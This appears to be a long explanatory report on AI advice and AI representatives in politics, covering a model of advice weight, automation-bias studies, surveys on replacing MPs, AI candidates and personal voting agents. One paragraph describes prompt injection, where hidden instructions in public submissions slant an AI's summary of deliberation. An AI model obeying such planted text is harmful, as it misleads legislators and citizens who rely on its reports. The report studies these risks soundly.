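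A much smaller shift would still matter. For the last column below, we assume that advice is at full strength and that the politicians who disagree with it are spread evenly from mildly to firmly opposed.

| How far the politician moves towards the advice first | AI's actual weight | Disagreements that AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 33% |
| 10% of the way | 32.5% | 48% |
| 20% of the way | 40% | 67% |
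| 30% of the way | 47.5% | 90% |
| Halfway | 62.5% | 100% |

Once politicians move more than a third of the way towards the AI's position, they always vote as full-strength advice recommends. They follow weaker advice less often. For example, if the AI leans only slightly in favour, at 0.3, a politician who starts at −1 and moves halfway towards that position still votes against.

A politician who changes position after AI advice has not necessarily done anything wrong. The advice may contain a good argument, as a colleague's speech could, and deliberation is meant to let good arguments change people's minds. Whether the politician has delegated the vote depends on whether they judged the reasons, which the model doesn't establish. But the model does show that the stated weight is a poor measure of AI's real influence, because nobody can see how much of the politician's "own" 75% came from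 the advice.

The politician could measure a recommendation's influence by writing down a position before opening it. Psychologists who study advice-taking divide the distance a person moves by the distance between their first view and the advice. If the politician moves from −0.8 to 0.1 when the advice is at 1, the advice has a weight of 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 0.5. An office that kept such a record for a year would know far more about its dependence on AI than one that had only set a percentage for how much weight AI should carry.

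Even if every politician keeps to a limit on the weight they give a recommendation, the effects can add up across a parliament. In a hypothetical chamber whose members' positions are spread evenly from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), a vote would be close to a tie. If every member received the same full-strength recommendation to vote in favour and gave it a quarter of the weight in their decision, everyone above −1/3 would vote in favour. That is two thirds of the chamber, enough in many countries to change the constitution. Real members follow party whips and may use different tools, which would weaken the effect, but it could be just as strong if the whips used the same tool.

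The model also takes the AI's position as given, but outsiders may be able to influence it. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British exercise in public deliberation to study prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or slanted wording in text that an AI will read. Such attacks can amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus the AI reports. A recommendation based on public submissions to a committee could be attacked the same way, and a lobbyist who changed the AI's position would influence every member who relied on it.

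### Whether officials defer to algorithms

The best evidence on how far voting recommendations would move real politicians comes from people in other jobs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the third with civil servants. They tested for automation bias by comparing how readily participants followed an algorithm's prediction and an equivalent one from a human expert when other information gave reason to doubt the prediction. They did not find this bias in any of the experiments, as participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

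This and the research on rubber-stamping that lawyers cite when they call for meaningful human involvement can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If people follow an expert's advice and an algorithm's advice 80% of the time each, they show no special deference to the algorithm, but they still usually follow it. In the voting model, what matters is how far the advice moves the politician, whether or not a human adviser would have moved them just as far.

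Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. They found it in the second experiment, for both human and algorithmic advice, but not among the civil servants in the third. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by relying on a biased algorithm. If so, public criticism can change how officials use advice, at least for a while.

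Politicians may give advice less weight than these civil servants do in some cases and more in others. They have public positions to defend and opponents who will point out a change of mind, so they may resist advice that contradicts their party. They also vote on many subjects they know little about, often at short notice, and advice is most tempting when they have no view of their own. In the model, a member who starts at zero, with no view either way, follows the AI every time, however little weight they have agreed to give it.

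The kind of advice has also changed. The Dutch experiments tested predictions, whereas a current chatbot can explain its recommendation, answer objections and keep arguing. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT changed some people's minds even after they had read warnings about its political bias. People answering a survey have less at stake than members of parliament, but the result suggests that evidence about predictions could understate a chatbot's influence.

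No known study has measured how much AI voting recommendations sway elected representatives. One obstacle is access to their records. AlgorithmWatch focused its research on government officials in Germany and Switzerland partly because governments publish more than politicians outside government, and freedom of information rules often give better access to their records. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting representatives or their staff for an experiment. Each participant would record a view on an unfamiliar bill, receive a randomly assigned AI recommendation for or against it, and then say how they would vote.

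Such an experiment should also check for a political version of selective adherence, in which members accept advice that supports their party and dismiss the rest. AI would then reverse few votes, but it could still change the debate. Suppose a member leans slightly in favour of a bill, at 0.2 on a scale where 0 is undecided and 1 is firmly in favour. If the AI's advice is firmly in favour and the member moves halfway towards it, they end up at 0.6. They still vote for the bill, but colleagues who oppose it must now move them three times as far to change their vote.

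## AI in place of the representative

A representative who follows every AI recommendation has delegated their vote but still holds the seat. Some proposals would give the seat to an AI or do without representatives. These proposals take three forms, which differ in who can intervene when the AI goes wrong.

| Proposal | Who casts the vote | Who could remove or correct the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An AI holds a seat or office | The AI | Whoever appointed it and whoever maintains the software; voters only if the post comes up for election |
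| A human wins the seat and promises to vote as an AI directs | The human | Voters, at the next election; the human, by breaking the promise |
| A personal AI agent votes or deliberates for one citizen | The agent | The citizen, by giving it new instructions or replacing it |

The best-known AI in office is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named minister responsible for public procurement in September 2025. Rama can dismiss Diella, and parliament can remove him from office. But engineers could change how the system works overnight, in effect replacing the minister without telling anyone.

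A human representative who has promised to obey an AI can still refuse an absurd instruction. This is a safeguard, but voters can't rely on the promise, because many constitutions leave members free to vote as they like. The AI's supplier can intervene too. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. OpenAI, whose technology VIC used, took action against it for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. If Miller had already been mayor, a private company could have disrupted the city's government.

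A personal agent is the easiest of the three to correct, because it takes only one dissatisfied person to correct it. But that person must first find out what the agent did, and someone who uses an agent to avoid following politics may not check.

### What half of Europeans agreed to in 2021

The most widely reported evidence that people want AI in parliament comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, a survey of 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. It asked how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm" with access to their data "to maximise your interests". Across the European countries, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, 46% in Germany, 31% in the UK, 40% in the United States and 75% in China.

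The university headed its press release *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. The survey question did not mention robots, and the proposal would have replaced only some members. The headline also left out that there would be fewer human politicians, which König thought might explain many of the favourable answers. In Germany, politicians were arguing about how to shrink the Bundestag, which had grown to 709 members. A German who only wanted fewer politicians could express that by choosing "somewhat in favour".

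Oscar Jonsson, one of the survey's authors, also attributed the result to discontent with politics and politicians, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021). Two other features of the question probably raised support. It described the algorithm as serving the respondent's own interests, which no lawmaker can do for everyone when interests conflict. It also had no "don't know" option, so undecided people had to pick a side.

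Another answer in the same survey suggests that the question measured more than trust in AI. When IE University asked Europeans whether they would prefer AI or a human to decide on their welfare payments, only 30% chose AI. Taken literally, the two results mean that many people would let AI write the welfare rules but not apply them. König's German respondents had the opposite preference, accepting AI most readily in routine administration. Support may have been lower on the welfare question partly because respondents had to choose AI over a human, rather than just agree with a proposal.

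König's survey took place only seven months after IE University's, and about 10% of respondents were open to AI replacing politicians. With roughly 250 people per country, the IE figure for Germany could be off by about six points, far too little to explain the difference. König's cut-off was not especially strict either. The difference is most likely due to the wording. Only about 15% of IE University's German respondents were strongly in favour, which is much closer to König's figure.

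A researcher could settle the matter by asking a random half of respondents about cutting the same seats and leaving them empty. If about as many favoured that, the 46% would be poor evidence of attitudes to AI.

### Later questions from the same university

IE University does not seem to have repeated the question. *European Tech Insights 2025* explains that its researchers write a new set of questions each year, so the surveys can't show a trend. Three of the surveys covered AI making political decisions, each in a different way.

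| Year and question | Europe | Germany | Spain | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: prefer AI to make important decisions about running the country | about 25% | about a third | – | about a third |
| 2021: fewer parliamentarians, with their seats going to AI | 51% | 46% | 66% | 31% |
| 2024: trust an AI app to vote for you | 21% | 21% | 10.5% | 7% |

The 2019 figures come from IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019). The two UK figures are almost the same, although comparing only the headlines would suggest that support doubled in two years.

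For *European Tech Insights 2024*, IE University asked people to imagine an app that uses their political opinions to suggest candidates, then asked whether they would trust it to vote on their behalf. Such an app would be a personal agent, not an AI member of parliament. The survey covered more than 3,000 people in ten countries (Davies, *Europeans don’t trust AI when it comes to elections*, 2024). Among those aged 18 to 24, 35% said they would trust the app, compared with 9% of those over 65. In a small separate sample of public servants, only 5% said they would.

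Spaniards were the most supportive of the nine European publics in 2021 and the second least supportive of ten in 2024. Many Spaniards in 2021 may have been mainly expressing their opinion of their politicians rather than a willingness to hand political decisions to AI, which would help explain the difference.

The 2025 survey asked whether people would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss, and 90% chose the human. It did not ask about AI in parliament, and a boss's job differs from a lawmaker's. Still, if half of Europeans really wanted algorithms to make their laws, more than a tenth would probably have chosen the AI boss.

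### American voters under 40

A more recent American poll produced similar headlines. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from 31 October to 2 November 2025. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey.

The original questionnaire, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025), gave people a reason for change before each proposal. The results below are from the firm's *Toplines* (2025).

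| Proposal, if AI continues to improve | What people read first | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take power from most human lawmakers and let AI control most public policy | Many Americans are unhappy with officials, agencies and politicians | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Revise the Constitution so that AI determines people's rights | Many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court | 36% | 56% | 9% |
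| Let AI control the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths from war | Wars continue around the world, including in Ukraine | 35% | 56% | 9% |

None of the questions gave a reason for leaving things as they are. This probably raised support, though the phrase "take power away" may have put some people off. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the first question without its opening remarks, so its readers could not judge their effect. Asking a random half of respondents the questions without these remarks would have shown how much the remarks mattered.

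The Heartland Institute had an interest in alarming results, since it needed a large number to support its warning. Heartland's *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025) called the findings "shocking", and Donald Kendal of Heartland told Rasmussen Reports that they showed "an AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans. The Washington Times describes Kendal as director of Heartland's Socialism Research Center, and the questionnaire lists StoppingSocialism.com as a partner. This doesn't mean that anyone falsified the data, and the full questions were published, so they can be checked.

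The answers to the three questions are also surprisingly similar. Support fell by only six points between the first proposal and the last, even though a later parliament or Congress can undo a bad policy but might be unable to undo a decision by an AI that controlled several countries' armies. Some respondents may have thought hard and decided to trust AI with everything. Others may have agreed with whatever they read, or used all three questions to complain about how things are going.

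Kendal's own explanation is close to the last of these. He thinks many young people see institutions as so broken that AI could hardly make things worse. In König's survey, though, dissatisfaction with democracy was only weakly linked to accepting AI in politicians' place. Discontent may therefore make people more likely to agree with a question that opens by mentioning it, without making them much more likely to want AI lawmakers.

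Even taken at face value, the poll doesn't show what Americans in general think, because it left out everyone over 39 and support seems to fall with age even among the young. Among voters aged 18 to 24, 40% would give AI control of the militaries, compared with 30% of those aged 35 to 39. Men were more willing than women to let AI control policy (46% to 37%).

### What a few hundred votes can show

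Elections seem to offer a better test, because voters have to act on their views. Three candidates have put AI at the centre of their campaigns. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to bring AI into its government. Matsuda is human, although König describes the contest as an AI running for mayor. He won about 4,000 votes, roughly a tenth of the total. In the UK's 2024 general election, Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and offered to let constituents steer his votes in Parliament through an AI system. He received fewer than 200 votes. Miller received just over 300 in Cheyenne.

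These results are weak evidence of whether people who say in surveys that they would accept AI politicians mean it, because people vote for many reasons at once. They care about parties and policies, they avoid wasting a vote on someone who can't win, and they may never have heard of an independent candidate. Some people also vote for a novelty candidate as a joke or a protest.

An AI candidate's small vote total is a poor measure of how many people would accept an AI making political decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 50,000 people vote and 10% of them, or 5,000, would accept AI decisions. If a fifth of those people have heard of the candidate, and a fifth of that group care enough about the idea to abandon their usual party, the candidate gets 200 votes. Now suppose that 40%, or 20,000, would accept AI decisions, but only a tenth of them have heard of the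 candidate and only a tenth of that group would switch. The candidate again gets 200 votes, although four times as many people accept the idea.

The low totals show that enthusiasm for AI was not strong enough to overcome these obstacles. A major-party candidate who made the same promise would be a much better test, especially if pollsters asked supporters whether the promise had attracted them or put them off.

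Albania provides no behavioural evidence, because Rama's party won the May 2025 election four months before Diella became a minister. No known poll has measured what Albanians think of the appointment.

### An agent for every citizen

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which personal software agents help citizens take part in many more decisions than they could manage alone. Gudiño-Rosero, whose thesis develops the idea, places it between representative and direct democracy.

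Parties offer policies in bundles, so someone who likes one party's taxes and another's energy policy has to give up one of them. Direct democracy would let people choose each policy separately, but few have time to study every bill. Augmented democracy would address the bundling problem by having each citizen train an agent, sometimes called a digital twin, that learns what they want and uses this to judge proposals they have never seen.

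Giving each voter an AI agent is the delegate model of representation, with one delegate per voter. Gudiño-Rosero argues that competition between AI suppliers would reduce the risk of manipulation, because people could switch, but accepts that the risk exists with every kind of supplier. Letting an agent suggest choices would be assistance, while letting it vote unchecked would be delegation.

Using AI agents in place of representatives depends on whether the agents get people's preferences right. Gudiño-Rosero, Hidalgo and a colleague tested this using 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, made by 267 Brazilians during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained several language models on half the participants' choices and on details such as their age, education and political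 leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of details.

The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also usually beat a rule that left-wingers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's, so they could detect differences that party loyalty doesn't explain.

These agents were less personal than the name suggests. They predicted a person's choices from those of similar people, without any data on that person's own choices. An agent that had talked with its owner for months should do better. Current models should too, since the best performer in this test was Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

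The errors were also uneven. The models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without, even after the researchers balanced the training data. This could matter more than the average accuracy. Imagine a bill that 45% of citizens support and 55% oppose, on which everyone's agent votes:

| Agents' accuracy | Votes for the bill | Result |
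|---|---|---|
| 77% for everyone | 47% | The bill fails, as most people want |
| 85% for supporters, 70% for opponents | 55% | The bill passes against the majority's wishes |

In the second row, agents correctly vote for the bill on behalf of 38% of citizens (85% of 45) and wrongly on behalf of another 16.5% (30% of 55). Average accuracy is about 77% in both rows. Errors partly cancel out when the error rate is the same for supporters and opponents, but different rates transfer votes from one side to the other, even though no single citizen's agent would look especially bad.

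Agents may be more useful for estimating what a whole group wants. A random 5% of the Brazilian participants, about 13 people, captured only about 30% of the variation in how popular each proposal was with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for more of the participants raised this to about 75%. A representative could use such estimates as research and still decide how to vote.

### How people rate an agent that speaks for them

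Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, reported what happened when people tried being represented by an agent. The 746 American participants each had to help divide a budget between four priorities in AI safety policy, using three methods in random order:

- They joined a discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people.
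- An agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion.
- A single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy without any discussion.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. People rated the agent method about as fair as taking part themselves, and rated both fairer than the single AI. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said.

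Anthis and colleagues write that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. This figure matches the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures, a questionnaire after each method. On the ten-point scale, agents closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or just over half. Agents closed 40% of the gap in the ratings that participants gave during the process.

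Accuracy does not seem to explain why people still preferred to speak for themselves. The gap between taking part directly and being represented by an agent stayed almost the same after the researchers allowed for how accurate people thought their agent had been. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Taking part directly also changed people's own budgets more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent took part. People who send an agent to the debate have less chance to be persuaded, which Burke would have considered a serious loss.

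The study did not compare agents with elected representatives. Citizens already have someone else speak for them in parliament, so an agent that feels worse than taking part themselves might still feel better than an MP who never replies. The budgets were also not binding, and people may be more relaxed about an agent when nothing depends on what it agrees to. Participants were evenly split on how agents would compare with a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried the human version in the experiment.

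Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence, and the researchers' simulations support that worry. In almost 6,000 discussions between agents representing invented people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude, and less if they ran on a Mistral model. Two citizens with one agent each could therefore have unequal influence because one had written better instructions or chosen a different supplier.

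## What explains where people draw the line

Anthis and colleagues' experiment suggests that people object to AI in politics for reasons beyond doubts about its accuracy. Research on AI in politics and government points to five main explanations for where people draw the line, any of which could be wrong.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not competent enough | People accept AI once it performs better | People still object to AI that they believe performs better |
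| People lose control, and nobody answers for mistakes | Rights to inspect, challenge and reverse decisions raise acceptance | Such rights make no difference |
| People want a person to hear them | People object to AI that deals with citizens, even if it decides nothing | People feel just as well heard by AI |
| People like or dislike AI in general | Opinions of AI elsewhere predict opinions of AI in parliament | The two are unrelated |
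| Democracy requires elected people to decide | Objections depend on what people think democracy is for, and extend to unelected humans | People with different ideas of democracy object equally, or people gladly let unelected humans decide |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, partly because they explain different things. General feelings about AI may explain why one person accepts more than another, but they can't explain why the same person accepts an AI summary of a bill and rejects an AI vote on it. Competence, control and the wish to be heard could explain that, because they depend on the task. Beliefs about democracy could help explain both.

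### When better performance is enough

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2019 experiment in which 2,143 people in the UK chose between pairs of systems for processing permits. Everyone compared systems for work visas. Half also compared systems for parking permits that depended on where people live, which left officials little discretion. The other half also compared systems for permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion. The researchers varied each system's features at random. The table shows how some of these features changed the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

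| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Nobody can find out how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Humans make 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 (may be chance) | +1 (may be chance) |

People seem to care about both how accurate an AI system is and whether they can appeal its decisions. For visas, accuracy looks twice as important as the right to appeal, but that depends on the range of accuracy the researchers chose. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% added only 10 points for visas and 7 or 8 for parking. Once a system is fairly accurate, letting people appeal may therefore win as much support as making it more accurate.

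Human involvement mattered surprisingly little, and it seldom made up for other faults. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that people want a human in the loop, because every description said that an administrator processed the application, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision. Every option also included AI, so the experiment shows which kinds of AI people prefer, but not whether they would rather have none.

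A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School covers a much wider range of work. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from Americans, according to the abstract in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI's existing abilities, and 58% when the researchers described AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. But 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, stayed off-limits however good the AI was.

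Judges in administrative cases were among the occupations that people least wanted to automate. Replacing them with AI scored 5.62 on a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, compared with 5.91 for clergy and 2.17 for file clerks. Like representatives, these judges use public authority to make decisions that bind other people. Harvard's D3 research institute lists public speaking among the features that protected occupations share, and representatives also do a lot of it. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that support for AI as a tool that helps human workers was 94–96%, so the gap between helping and replacing also exists outside politics.

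Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance would fade as AI improves. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, however, found that most of the people it identified as opponents of AI said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. Both findings can be right because most participants in that research did not oppose AI, and average opinion could shift a long way while a minority refused to move. Opponents may also be more willing to change their minds than they expect.

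Two other results suggest that competence is only part of the explanation. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found that people had become less willing to let AI make decisions such as whether to grant a loan or release a prisoner, even though AI had improved enormously after 2022. Competence could still explain this if becoming more familiar with AI had lowered people's opinion of its abilities. The German budget experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants rated an identical budget lower when AI alone had decided it.

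### Faster service and less control

The best evidence on control comes from Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They start from principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when someone (the principal) hands a task to someone else (the agent) without being able to watch everything the agent does. Political scientists use the same theory for the chain from voters to civil servants. Wuttke and his co-authors argue that AI adds three problems to this chain:

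- **Assessability:** people can't tell how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency:** the government loses the staff and knowledge it would need to manage without the system.
- **Contestability:** people have no effective way to challenge a decision.

To find out how the public reacts to these problems, the researchers recruited 1,198 people in the UK through Prolific. Everyone read three short descriptions, in random order, of how the state might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each description came in one of five randomly assigned versions. In one version, human officials did the work. In another, AI did much of it, with benefits such as faster service and lower costs. The other three described the same benefits, but each added one of the three problems.

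After each description, people rated how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they were losing control. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same.

AI that brought only benefits raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised the feeling of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Both rose in all three areas of government. Adding any of the three problems raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level under human officials. Among people who read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read only about AI's benefits, perhaps because the second group thought the state in the description already used enough. Among those who read about one of the problems, between 66% and 71% wanted less AI.

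The rise in trust may be due more to speed than to AI. In the descriptions, human officials made mistakes and took four to six weeks to process a standard welfare claim, while the AI took days. A human office that worked as fast might have earned just as much trust. The loss of control is more revealing, because better service can't explain it. People felt less in control of the state even after reading that it had become faster and cheaper. If they had only doubted AI's competence, reading that it performed well should not have had that effect.

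The versions with added problems are less clear evidence because each described, in strong language, a risk that had already come true. The version about dependency in the tax office reported errors that nobody had the expertise to trace, so readers could have been reacting to bad performance as well as lost control. The one about contestability ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Milder descriptions would probably have had smaller effects.

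In the contestability version, a human auditor officially signs every tax assessment but has no time to check it, and AI handles the first round of objections. The budget experiment had left open whether people would mind if politicians approved AI's proposals without examining them. Reactions to the tax description suggest that they would if they knew, so a human signature alone may not make AI acceptable. But people may also have been reacting to AI's handling of objections.

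Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success". AI first makes a service faster and cheaper, so people trust the government more and the government uses more AI. The government then lets go of experienced staff it no longer needs. By the time a serious problem appears, nobody is left who can check the system or do the work without it. People realise how little control they have, and trust collapses.

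The same could happen in a member's office, with constituents approving of each step. Suppose software drafts replies so well that the office lays off two of its three caseworkers. Constituents get answers within a day and are pleased. Two years later the rules on a disability benefit change, the software keeps applying the old ones, and the remaining caseworker has never handled such a claim without it.

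The experiment did not test this sequence, because it compared people who read different descriptions at the same time. It shows that people dislike the final outcome when they read a description of it, but not that governments which start with successful AI will end up there, or that the public would notice. If nobody noticed, people might not lose trust as control disappeared.

### Whether people want a person to listen

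If people object to AI only when it takes control, they should not mind if it takes notes at a meeting. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested something close to this with 1,850 people in Germany. The study covered twelve tasks in an organised online discussion of politics, such as summarising participants' comments, checking facts or keeping the tone civil. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three done by AI and three by human moderators. The wording was otherwise nearly always the same.

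People were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task. Their willingness was 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and the share above the midpoint fell from 47% to 40%. They also rated the discussion's expected quality 0.29 points lower, and the share with a favourable view of it fell from 57% to 48%. This AI penalty appeared even though most of the tasks carried little authority.

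The penalty also varied by task. People were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions, mapped arguments or combined opinions, but they rated AI fact-checkers about the same as human ones. Whoever writes a summary decides how much of each participant's contribution to keep, so people who want a fair hearing might care more about who does that task than about who checks facts. They might also just expect AI to summarise badly, even when they read identical descriptions of the AI and human versions.

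Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people who had shown no interest in at least one of the AI versions to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and only 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people feel heard by a process. In an experiment with 181 people, Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences of policy issues, then displayed them alongside predictions of each policy's support. People who explored the display trusted the process more and saw it as more legitimate, even though every decision went against their own preferences. This may be because the display let them learn about other people's lives. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have preferred a human interviewer, but it makes it unlikely that using AI always undermines an attempt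 to listen.

### Breaking the unwritten rules of campaigning

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) proposes that people judge a use of AI by whether it violates norms, which are shared expectations about proper conduct. It reports three studies run in 2024 with more than 7,600 Americans in total. In the first, 1,199 people judged a selection of fifteen ways that campaigns use AI. The table shows the shares who were worried by some of these uses or saw them as norm violations.

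| How the campaign uses AI | Worried | Norm violation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to spend its resources | 50% | 48% |
| Transcription | 54% | 53% |
| Writing | 63% | 55% |
| Testing messages and researching opinion | 61% | 55% |
| Automating interactions | 68% | 64% |
| Deceptive robocalls | 69% | 64% |
| Faking grassroots support on social media | 76% | 70% |

The researchers classed automated interactions, such as chatbots that talk to volunteers and supporters, as routine campaign operations, but these bothered people about as much as deceptive robocalls. That fits the wish to deal with a person. More than six in ten also worried about the use of AI for writing, which many campaigns would consider harmless. But a majority saw even transcription as a norm violation, though it is hard to think of a norm that it breaks. Some people probably disapproved of any use of AI in politics.

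The second study randomly divided 1,985 people into four groups. Three groups each read about one way campaigns use AI, either for deception, voter outreach or internal operations, and the fourth read nothing. Reading about deception caused the most worry and the strongest sense that campaigns had broken norms. It also made people feel less in control of their own lives, and 38% of that group supported halting AI development, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. However, it did not make people think worse of the parties.

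The third study tested this more directly with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some of them read that a Democratic or a Republican candidate had used AI to deceive voters. Democrats and Republicans saw the deception as more of a norm violation when their own side was responsible, but they liked their party no less than people who had read nothing did. Independents did not rate either party lower.

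This result may differ from the AI penalty in Pew's survey about candidates' speeches because Pew asked people to predict their own reaction, while Jungherr and colleagues compared the ratings of people who had and had not learned about a deception. Jungherr and colleagues also measured opinions of whole parties, which one candidate's behaviour may hardly affect, so opinions of an individual member of parliament could still fall.

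Perceived norm violation is a useful measure of disapproval, but it doesn't show why people disapprove. A voter may think a campaign chatbot violates norms because it is dishonest, because supporters deserve a human reply, or because AI has no place in politics. The experiments also can't establish that perceived norm violations caused the other reactions, because changing what people read about could have affected more than their sense of norms.

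### How far general feelings about AI go

In the German deliberation experiment, the size of the AI penalty depended strongly on people's general feelings about AI. The penalty for willingness to take part was 0.30 points for someone with an average level of concern about AI's risks to society, and it grew by 0.13 points with each extra point of concern on a seven-point scale. By that estimate, it would be 0.56 points for someone two points more worried than average and 0.04 for someone two points less worried. Believing in AI's benefits made the penalty smaller, and so did thinking of AI as humanlike. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

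Feelings about AI also carry over from one use to another. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes research in which Americans' moral views of AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions all reflected one underlying attitude. Someone who is more hostile than their neighbour to AI art will therefore probably be more hostile to AI legal tools too. The particular use can still matter, since both people could object much more to the legal tools than to the art.

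How acceptable people find AI depends heavily on what it is used for. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 12 uses of AI from a list of 100, which ranged from thanking an assistant to launching nuclear weapons. Differences between the uses accounted for 37% of the variation in individual ratings. Participants also marked whether they thought each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. These five judgments predicted 91% of the variation in the uses' average acceptability, compared with 70% for risk and benefit alone.

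Uses of AI by organisations, including governments, scored lower when more people thought they reduced accountability, but there was no clear difference for personal uses. If everyone thought an organisation's use of AI reduced accountability, its predicted score was 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale than if nobody did. The equivalent drops were 2.3 points for dishonesty and 2.6 for unnaturalness. Accountability therefore seems to be only part of the objection, and an office that resolved it could still face complaints that its use of AI was dishonest or unnatural.

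These figures probably overstate how well the five judgments explain acceptance, because the same people gave both the judgments and the acceptance ratings. Someone who hates an idea may judge it badly on all five. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the share that the five judgments predicted fell to 47%.

### From tax offices and campaigns to parliament

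None of these experiments described an elected representative at work. Findings about administration should carry over best to research and casework, where an answer can be right or wrong. For example, AI could be right 99% of the time about which benefit a constituent should claim. Higher accuracy won so much support for permit systems, but it has no clear equivalent in many votes, such as one on assisted dying, because people disagree about what the right vote would be. This may be one reason people in the UK told Haesevoets and colleagues that AI was more suitable for less ideological decisions.

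Given the research on authenticity that Suvanto and colleagues cite, accuracy may also do less to increase support for AI that drafts speeches than for AI that issues parking permits, where few people look for authenticity.

People also have different ways to correct these decisions. An applicant can appeal a visa refusal, but nobody can appeal a member's vote, and voters usually have to wait for the next election. People might therefore feel a greater loss of control if AI decided votes in parliament than if it processed tax returns. They might instead feel a smaller loss if they already feel they have little control over parliament.

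In the permit experiment, when parking officials had a lot of discretion, people saw little reason to give them a larger share of the decision, possibly because they feared favouritism. This doesn't show that people want less human judgment in politics, because parking officials are unelected, whereas voters choose representatives partly for their judgment.

Campaign studies are more relevant to drafting and replies than to decisions. A candidate's staff and a member's staff do much the same writing and answer many of the same people, but campaigns don't make decisions on the public's behalf. Strong party loyalty in the United States may also protect parties there more than elsewhere. The German deliberation experiment was about discussions that participants might join themselves, so it is most relevant when a member or committee uses AI to run a public consultation and least relevant when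 members debate with each other.

### Separating objections to advice from objections to decisions

König's survey showed that for tasks with little authority, general feelings about AI best predict who will object. Which of these tasks people object to most seems to depend on AI's competence and on the wish to deal with a person. Competence matters most for research, because a briefing is useful only if it is correct. It matters less for speeches, where people seem to object more to AI writing the words than to their quality. For replies, Kreps and Jakesch's experiments suggest that competence and human involvement both matter.

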